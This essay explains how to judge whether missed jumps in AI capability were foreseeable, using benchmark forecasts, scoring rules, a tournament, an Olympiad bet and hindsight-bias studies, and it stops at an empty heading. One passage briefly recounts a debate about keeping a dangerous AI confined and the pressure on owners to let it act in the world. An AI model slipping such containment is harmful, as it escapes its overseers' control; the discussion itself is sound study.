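# How to judge whether a missed jump in AI capability was foreseeable

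## What it means to miss a capability jump

From early 2025 to late 2026, nearly everyone who forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems would be able to do, and by when, guessed too low. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had been more bullish than most, estimating in August 2025 that the best AI system would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. AI systems solved 40% of it by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

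After a missed jump, one person might say the signs were all there and another that nobody could have known. They may not disagree, because "foreseeable" covers claims of very different strength, and they may have different forecasters, dates or outcomes in mind.

### Benchmarks, jumps and forecasts

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put that point at 90% for FrontierMath. Their panel (LEAP) collects regular forecasts from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

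A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. A gain may therefore be a jump against one trend but fit another. In early 2025, Todd recalls, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the two. The size of a gain also depends on the scale used to measure it. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had been treating the first more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

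Forecasters miss a capability jump when they give it a low probability or make no forecast when one was due. They do not miss every steep gain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey began and 24% for those who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

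A forecast can give an outcome little probability only if it is a spread of probabilities and not a single number. Cotra (2026) gives an example from software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a system completes about half the time. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% credible interval, which is a range that the forecaster believes has a 60% chance of containing the true value.

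In February, with ten months to go, a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra's guess for the end of the year rose to over 100 hours. A result outside the January forecast's interval would not by itself discredit the forecast, since a good 60% interval misses the truth two times in five. But 100 hours is far into the top fifth of that forecast, where it had put little probability. METR's task suite was also close to saturation, so the statistical uncertainty around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Near saturation, it is hard to establish how much capability has improved, and therefore hard to judge who predicted it.

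Forecasts of dates have the same form. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a question on a public forecasting site about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, one of which people had solved. As of August 2025, its 18 forecasters together gave a 26.8% chance that AI would solve one and that the proof would be published in a journal before 2030. Their median date was August 2035, with a one-in-four chance of a date after October 2044.

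Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasting, mostly on geopolitical questions. Those on the LEAP panel either finished in the top 2% for a year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or did very well on a public forecasting site. How far that skill carries over to AI is an open question. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most.

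### Foreseen, foreseeable, at fault

We can find out whether anyone foresaw a jump by looking up who wrote what. The jump was foreseeable if a competent person, using the evidence obtainable with reasonable effort by a stated date, would have given it substantial probability. Whether someone was at fault for not foreseeing it also depends on what that person had a duty to do.

Whether anyone predicted a jump and whether it was foreseeable are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Among thousands of forecasts, a few extreme ones will be right by chance, so a correct forecast gives little reason to think the evidence pointed to the jump. The evidence can also be readily available while nobody responsible for looking at it does so.

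It can be hard to tell even whether anyone predicted a development, as an exchange from 2024 shows. Gloor wrote in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024) that apparently no one had highlighted a future in which companies steadily release more capable AI tools for profit and connect them to the internet, which would make the older debate about keeping a dangerous AI sealed off largely irrelevant. A commenter then quoted a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which argued that owners of a confined AI would feel strong pressure to let it act in the world. Another reader replied, half joking, that they had bought the later book containing this argument but never found the passage because it was in chapter 22.

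Somebody had foreseen the jump, but that does not settle whether reasonable effort would have turned up chapter 22, which was also online. Gloor acknowledges that the feeling of "I could have seen this coming" may be hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened.

### How strong a claim "foreseeable" makes

A claim that something was foreseeable has a definite form. Given the evidence E that was obtainable at the time, a competent person would have put the probability of the outcome by some date T at p or higher:

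P(outcome by T, given E) ≥ p

What it means to call a jump foreseeable depends on the probability p and the time horizon T. The weakest claim is that the jump was a possibility worth listing, with a probability that was not negligible. A stronger claim gives it substantial probability, and a still stronger one says it was more likely than not over some long horizon. The strongest claim is that a competent person would have expected the jump by roughly the time it came.

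LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a panel's estimates, made in August and September 2025, of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. This example assumes that the result is correct and, for the sake of argument, that the medians were exactly what the evidence of September 2025 supported. The second assumption is a large one, since the medians record what the panel believed, and a real review would have to assess whether the panel reasoned well.

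| Strength | Claim | Panel median | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | More than a negligible chance by 2027 | 10% | Yes |
| Substantial probability | At least 20% by 2030 | 20% | Just |
| More likely than not | Over 50% by 2040 | 60% | Yes |
| Due by a certain date | Over 50% by 2027 | 10% | No |

"They should have seen it coming" and "nobody could have expected it so soon" can both be right, if the first claim is about the first row and the second is about the last row. The second row passes with the bar at 20% but would fail at 25%. The result also depends a good deal on which expert is taken to represent the competent person, since a quarter of the panel gave at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less.

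The sensible default is to call a jump foreseeable if forecasters should have given it a substantial probability. Requiring only that the jump was possible is too lenient, because anyone can list everything that might happen, and such a list guides no one. Requiring that it was more likely than not is too strict, because many things happen that a careful forecaster had rightly given a 30% chance. Whatever threshold a verdict uses, it should state that threshold as a number.

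The evidence also supports stronger forecasts as time passes. Gloor thinks that before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it would have been a lot to ask that anyone single out today's kind of AI and give it non-trivial probability. In Gloor's view, something like the public shock over ChatGPT became foreseeable "as a possibility at the very least" somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which followed in 2020.

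### Whose miss, on what evidence, about what

Every verdict on a missed jump needs an evidence cutoff, the date after which no information may count in judging what a forecaster should have known. In the 2025 survey, a FrontierMath forecast that started from a best score of 2% should be judged differently from one that started from 24%, even though both answer the same question.

The cutoff also helps test excuses for a missed forecast. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had shown them a baseline of $4.7 billion that was partly months old, and later figures put the true starting point nearer $6.4 billion. The outdated baseline explains a small part of the miss, but most of it came from revenue growing almost fivefold. Many respondents extrapolated growth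 of two to three times a year, and Epoch AI points out that even three times $6.4 billion is only $19.2 billion.

Different people also have different evidence on the same day. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, Dan Mayland puts the chance of an AI-assisted solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a public remark from the head of Google DeepMind in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland suspected that some other panellists had never seen it. Because the remark was public, it counts as obtainable for all of them, whereas a laboratory's unpublished results count as obtainable only for that laboratory.

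What one may reasonably expect depends on who is being judged:

- Paid forecasters have taken money to think about the question, but often not much money or much time. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, about eight minutes each. Todd describes the forecasts made for the panel as rushed.
- Surveyed researchers know how AI systems work, which is a different skill from putting dates on what those systems will do. They owe an honest answer, and it is less clear that they owe a researched one.
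- Laboratories see their own results before anyone else does and decide what to release, so their cutoff is in effect later than everyone else's.
- Governments need not produce the forecast themselves, but they have to act on one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call their position an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

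The same authors wrote in February 2026 that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. After that date, a government could hardly claim that the possibility of an acceleration was unforeseeable, though it could still claim that nobody had shown one to be likely. Scholars who study intelligence agencies have faced this problem before. *Expectations from Estimative Intelligence and Anticipatory Foreign Policy* (Meyer, Michaels and colleagues, 2023) asks which standards are suitable for judging analysts, policy planners and decision-makers in retrospect, and when surprise should be expected and excused.

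A claim that someone missed a capability jump should specify the outcome as precisely as the person. Benchmark scores are the easiest outcomes to check. Qualitative abilities take more care. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) pairs easier tasks, given about an 80% chance by the end of the year, with harder ones given about 20%. One of the easier tasks was playing a video game such as Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Real-world effects are harder still, and a good record on one kind of outcome is weak evidence about another. The people who forecast FrontierMath almost exactly for 2025 got revenue wrong by half. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar split in Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical claims held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

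Sometimes the wording of a question alone decides whether there was a miss. Mayland gave the Millennium question 2% for 2027 because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. A proof found in September 2026 therefore could not be recognised before September 2028. If the September result holds up, 2% would have been badly wrong as a forecast of what AI could do in mathematics by 2027, but Mayland was forecasting the prize, and for that 2% was excellent. The same rule lowered other panellists' forecasts for 2027 and 2030, so the 10% and 20% in the table above partly reflect the waiting period.

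### Level, date and kind

One can measure the same error as a wrong level or a wrong date. The revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by nearly half. If revenue grew at a steady rate over 2025, it passed $16 billion in early August, which makes the forecast about five months late. The two measures differ greatly near a benchmark's ceiling. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 97%, only three points from the 94% that AI reached in September 2026, yet by Todd's own estimate progress came more than three years early. Dates are the better measure once scores are near the ceiling, because levels make the error look small.

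Missing the kind of ability or change is a different failure. Gloor describes it as forecasting well on narrow metrics while ignoring how the predicted development would change the world. For example, someone might have predicted language models' scores quite well but never considered that a public chatbot would make AI risk a mainstream political subject.

In a smaller case, respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", and OpenAI did. Many had reasoned, probably correctly, that AI would struggle to invent truly novel threats. But they underrated the chance that the rating would rise because AI gave novices real help with making such weapons.

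This kind of error can't be measured in percentage points, and often there is no forecast to score. The reviewer then has to judge whether someone should have asked the question in the first place. To avoid such errors, Gloor suggests writing out whole scenarios and looking for inconsistent futures, such as one where AI is as good as ChatGPT but nobody outside the field notices.

A forecast also misses when it predicts faster progress than actually occurs. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, but the best score was 80.9%. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as their own scenario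 of very rapid AI progress had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

By November the same forecasters had erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called that acceleration "very unexpected" and put it five months ahead of the scenario. According to the US government paper *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), American firms have also erred in both directions, adopting AI first more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and lately at close to the expected rate.

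Reviewers need to ask the same questions about evidence, cutoff, party and outcome when a forecast was too high. Some overestimates do well on these questions. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the arguments for a high SWE-Bench score were broadly sound, could not explain why the score had stopped near 81%, and advised forecasters as a group not to change much in response. Other overestimates would do worse, and a reviewer who examined only the low forecasts would not learn which. If only low forecasts were reviewed, forecasters would also soon learn that they could avoid criticism by predicting everything early.

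## Scoring the forecast against the outcome and against other forecasts

Once reviewers have settled whose forecast they are judging, on what evidence and about which outcome, they can measure the size of the miss, starting with the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, a group of superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and a group of experts had given it 8.6%. How much worse the superforecasters' number scores depends on the scoring rule.

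### Bits of surprise

A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is

−log₂ p

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the bit, and each halving of p adds one. Someone who gave the outcome 50% pays 1 bit, and someone who gave it 25% pays 2. The superforecasters' 2.3% costs 5.4 bits and the experts' 8.6% costs 3.5. Anyone who gave the outcome no chance at all pays an infinite penalty.

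The logarithmic score is "proper", which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines to mean that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has an 8% chance. If they report 8%, their expected penalty is 0.40 bits. If they report 16%, hoping to look prescient, the penalty is smaller when the event happens but larger when it doesn't, and their expected penalty rises to 0.44 bits.

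The Brier score is also proper. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It barely separates the two groups on Olympiad gold, with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The logarithmic score separates them more because the difference between two scores depends on the ratio of the forecasts, and the experts' 8.6% is nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. That makes it better for rare events, but reviewers should pick their scoring rule before they look at the results.

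A score on a single event can't establish that someone forecasts badly. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so someone who makes hundreds of 2.3% forecasts and sees none come true is probably setting them too high. A single surprising result is informative only when there is a rival forecast to compare. Someone who gave gold 16% thought it about seven times as likely as someone who gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the higher forecast by only that factor.

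### Four results from one tournament

Both figures for Olympiad gold come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar's account, written with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and wrote out their reasons, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

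By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities for four AI results: the Olympiad, MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty in bits | Domain experts | Penalty in bits |
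|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |

If "substantial probability" means at least 20%, the experts gave the outcome a substantial probability on all three benchmarks, while the superforecasters did so only on QuALITY, and barely. Both groups were well below 20% on the Olympiad.

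The wording and deadline of each question affect how much these numbers mean. The organisers asked in which year AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad. OpenAI's model did not enter the contest. The company tested it on the 2025 problems under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to a statement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). The institute counted gold-level work as the outcome, which seems right for a forecast of capability, though a participant who took "win" literally had reason to give a lower probability. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021) sets a stricter condition, which a closed model cannot satisfy however well it performs.

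The deadline matters a lot for forecasts on the MATH benchmark. Barnett (2021) asked on Metaculus what the best score would be before 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. Scores were climbing so fast that a deadline a few months earlier could have produced a different answer. A rule on whether systems may use a calculator could also have changed the answer.

Forecasts on two different questions about QuALITY missed in opposite directions. Models beat the tournament participants' expectations, but on the Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), the crowd forecast 80.6 and the result was 69.7. The two crowds also had different evidence, because Metaculus forecasters could keep updating after October 2022.

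The expert column may be based on very few people's forecasts. On two other AI questions in the tournament, Hadshar counts five and nine domain experts, against roughly 30 superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have had unusual views.

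### How unlikely were all four together?

If the four outcomes were independent, one could multiply the probabilities. For the superforecasters:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

That product is about 1 in 32,000, or 15 bits. For the experts, it is about 1 in 500, or 9 bits. Both figures make the failure look worse than it was.

The main problem is that the outcomes share causes. Better language models raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and also help with Olympiad problems. Suppose the superforecasters had put 5% on very fast progress and, in that scenario, given each of the three benchmark results an 80% chance and Olympiad gold a 40% chance. With suitably lower chances in slower scenarios, their four separate forecasts could have been exactly the same, yet the chance of all four results together would have been about 1 in 100. That joint chance could have been at most 2.3%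 (1 in 43), their forecast for gold alone, because all four results include gold. For the experts, the limit is 8.6% (1 in 12). Nobody asked the participants for a joint forecast, so the true figure for either group could lie anywhere in a wide range.

Multiplying the percentages also has a subtler problem. Nobody gives much probability to one exact benchmark score, so the percentages are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least that high, or of gold at least that early. An ideal forecaster's percentages would then be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, rather than clustered near 100%, and four of them would total 5.8 bits of surprise on average. Even if the outcomes are independent, four such percentages multiply to 1 in 500 or less about 13% of the time, so the experts' result is unremarkable. They multiply to 1 in 32,000 or less about 0.8% of the time, or roughly 1 time in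 130, which still counts against the superforecasters, but much less than odds of 1 in 32,000 would.

People also talk about these four questions because AI surprised them. Even an ideal forecaster answering 38 independent questions would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one outcome land in the top 2.3% of the forecast range. The same tournament's participants underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

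Lerch and colleagues use a simulation to show that selecting cases by their outcome can be badly misleading. Each outcome varies around a value that changes from case to case. One forecaster predicts that value exactly, while another, the "extremist", also knows it but always adds 2.5, a huge exaggeration when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. If reviewers keep only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, with an error of 1.61 against the first forecaster's 2.12.

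*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect a review only after an extreme event gain by exaggerating, since nobody checks their forecasts when nothing happens. Reviewers can avoid this problem by choosing which forecasts to check based on the probability given instead of the outcome. For example, they could collect every event that the superforecasters put below 10% and count how many happened.

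After these corrections, the superforecasters' forecasts still look too low. All four errors are in the same direction, and the experts' forecasts were more accurate in every case. But the four are closer to a single error, giving too little weight to fast progress in language models, than to four separate ones.

### Simple rules, crowds and peers

A penalty of 5.4 bits sounds bad, but it would be forgivable if everyone else had paid 6. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared participants across all 38 questions with several alternatives:

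- "No change" is a rule that predicts the present value again. Individual participants failed to beat it.
- Trend extrapolation carries the recent trend forward. Individual participants failed to beat this either.
- The crowd median is the middle forecast of all participants. It was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend.
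- Peers are people who faced the same questions at the same time. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall. The educated public did much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The results for the simple rules, like any comparison with a baseline, depend on the choice of questions. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on those. Metaculus analyzed its own AI questions and found that its crowd forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. It also disputed a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance, partly because the claim depended on a small subset of questions.

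Losing to a trend line does not by itself show that a forecaster was negligent, even if a paid forecaster could have drawn the line in a few minutes. The comparison covers many questions, so a forecaster can lose by adding a little noise to many stable quantities without ever making a serious mistake. The trend is also easier to pick out afterwards. Two trends were visible in early 2025, and a reviewer who now cites the faster one has used the outcome to choose it.

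A capability jump is by definition a break from the previous trend, so the trend line misses it too. If a forecaster does much worse than the trend line on some question, the outcome was probably near the trend, and the forecaster failed to foresee ordinary progress, which is more embarrassing than missing a jump. This failure suggests negligence if the forecaster could have drawn the line before the evidence cutoff, by a method that did not depend on the result, but departed from it without giving a reason. If the forecaster wrote down why the trend should slow and turned out to be wrong, a reviewer can assess that argument on its merits.

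Similarly, forecasters who can see the crowd median may depart from it, but they should be able to explain why. Peers' forecasts also indicate what other people made of similar evidence. The experts' 25% on MMLU is some reason to think that 7.2% was too low for someone with access to the same papers. Their 8.6% for Olympiad gold gives much less support to the claim that a competent person should have expected it.

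### "Someone predicted it"

People often argue that a jump was foreseeable because somebody foresaw it. Suppose that 200 people each make one bold prediction about AI and that each prediction has a 1% chance of coming true by luck alone. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So 87% of the time there will be somebody to interview, even if the evidence pointed nowhere.

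A forecaster who correctly predicts an extreme event may even be worse than average. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model to argue that such a success can indicate poor judgement, and they report supporting data from two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013) writes in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the survey forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those whose contrarian predictions came true once or twice were wrong more often than not.

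Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 forecasters.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to signals often do. As an illustration, suppose an outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasters see only a signal made up of the outcome plus noise of the same size. The best forecast is half the signal, which is what a careful forecaster predicts, while an overreactor predicts the full signal. If "extreme" means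 above 2, the overreactor predicts about 63% of the extreme outcomes and the careful forecaster only about 6%. But the overreactor's mean squared error is twice as large, and just 18% of the overreactor's extreme predictions come true, compared with 60% of the careful forecaster's.

The field data are thin. A critic at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objects that they run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the accuracy measure is unfamiliar. AI also differs from inflation, which tends to move around a fairly stable level. When a quantity is rising fast, a forecast that sounds extreme may just extend the trend. So the finding doesn't justify dismissing people who were right about AI. It does mean that one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, and that several are weaker evidence than they seem if they all follow from a general belief that AI progress will be fast.

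### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress differed, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. The terms, set out in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), required an AI built before the contest to reach gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. After the July 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the terms.

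Christiano's 8% forecast gets a penalty of 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast gets 2.6, so Yudkowsky gained one bit on Christiano. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. The amount depends on the wording of the forecast. Christiano recalled on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, that he had earlier estimated under 4% for the end of 2025, before looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. Scoring him on 4% would widen the gap to two bits.

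This is a weak example of one person seeing what others missed. Yudkowsky also thought gold unlikely, and Yudkowsky's 16% is below a 20% threshold. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to register a higher number, and eventually treated the figure as a flat 16%. Yudkowsky's estimate was also not unusually high. One commenter gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. A trader found the play-money market at 58% and bet it down to 40%, thinking this was a good bet.

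A dissenter's success would count for more if there were a record of all their forecasts, including the forgotten ones. In this case there is hardly any record. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for other predictions on which they disagreed and that would resolve soon, but could not find a clear-cut one.

A stated mechanism matters more, because a reviewer can check it against the evidence of the time. Christiano said that the hardest Olympiad problems looked very hard for machines and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also thought gold was more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, because an AI might get a lucky mix of problems in one of four contests. Yudkowsky gave a number and said that going further would need more thought. The commenter at 30%, when asked for reasons, offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people expected. That commenter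 scored better than either bettor, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the forecast about what the evidence of 2022 supported.

Another commenter, who had won an Olympiad silver medal, did state a mechanism. They thought algebraic solvers could probably already handle most geometry problems once someone had translated the text, and that programs had a better than even chance of solving easy combinatorics problems by 2024. In a favourable year like 2015, they thought, a dedicated program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

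Such a mechanism also yields other predictions worth checking. The geometry prediction held up. By April 2024, a system had solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for human gold medallists. But OpenAI's gold-level result came from a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the company stressed that it had not used a narrow, task-specific method. The commenter's argument is therefore good evidence that people could have foreseen gold as a real possibility, but it does little to show that anyone could have foreseen how it would be achieved.

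Christiano first suggested that someone who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much after he won the bet, then withdrew this as a recommendation. A commenter had proposed a factor of about 1.05, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano agreed that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them. Even if each win doubled Yudkowsky's relative weight, he would need five independent wins of this size to go from even odds to 32 to 1.

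## How knowing the outcome distorts the judgement

Anyone who now reviews the 2022 forecasts for Olympiad gold knows that AI reached it in 2025. To judge whether gold was foreseeable, a reviewer has to estimate what probability the 2022 evidence supported, and hindsight bias tends to push that estimate too high. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject. But raising the estimate somewhat may be legitimate, since an event having happened is a reason to think it was likely.

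### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. The passages described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two patients in therapy. Each event had four possible endings. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a last sentence that presented one of the endings as what had happened. Each After group read a different ending, so three of the four learned something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

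The Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The Before group gave a Gurka victory 21.3%, and students told that the Gurkas had won gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four endings each. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and the odds of unlikely endings rose the most.

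A doubling of the odds could easily change a verdict on foreseeability. If "substantial probability" means 20%, a reviewer who doubled the odds without noticing would call a jump foreseeable when the evidence supported a probability of only 11%. The same error would raise the tournament experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold to 16%. Reviewers who spend weeks on AI forecasts may well do better than students who spend half an hour on Nepal, but there is little reason to assume they avoid the bias.

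Trying to ignore the outcome did not help much. Fischhoff told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher than the Before group had, which was not significantly less than 10.8. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not been told the ending, had answered. This task is close to a reviewer's. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not.

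The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students told of a British victory gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, compared with 4.28 in the Before group and 4.11 among students told of a Gurka victory. Students who were told an ending but asked to ignore it mostly shifted their ratings in the same direction. A reviewer of AI forecasts who knows which line of research succeeded may similarly think that its early papers stood out at the time, which makes it harder to separate signals from noise.

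Attempts to replicate the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect with 431 people in Brazil. When Seda and colleagues pooled all the comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists another failure, by Pinto in 2024, in the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. But Pinto also looked at depressive symptoms, as Seda and colleagues did, and reported the result in almost the same words, so the two failures may not be independent.

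The bias probably exists, since studies with other designs have found it. Chen and colleagues also replicated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found the bias both when people recalled their own earlier estimates and when separate groups judged with and without the outcome. But its size varies too much for reviewers to correct for it by subtracting 10.8 points or halving the odds.

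### A flood, before and after

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether knowing the outcome changes decisions as well as estimates. They told 76 Stanford students about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone through the winter to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worth buying only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

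Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator, and 24% of them (6 of 25) chose to hire. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only what was known when the city decided, but 56.9% (29 of 51) held the city responsible. Most students who knew about the flood therefore faulted the city for a choice that three quarters of those who didn't know would have made.

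A trial also invites people to look for someone to blame, which may explain part of the gap. The students at the hearing were not necessarily right. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that have not happened yet. Still, the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, so an estimate below 10% was at least reasonable. The Jury Expert, a publication on jury research, describes a similar study by Hastie and colleagues (1999) about a railroad. Only 33% of participants would have stopped the trains beforehand, but 67% called the company negligent after a toxic spill.

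The flood study also suggests that some people reached a verdict first and picked a probability to fit. Students who favoured having the operator gave a flood about 16% at the hearing and 18% at the trial, while those against gave it about 7% in both settings. The gap between the settings came almost entirely from how many people were on each side of the 10% threshold. A reviewer with a 20% threshold for foreseeability could also pick a probability to fit a verdict, so it would be safer for one person to estimate the probability and another to apply the threshold.

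### Good decisions that turn out badly

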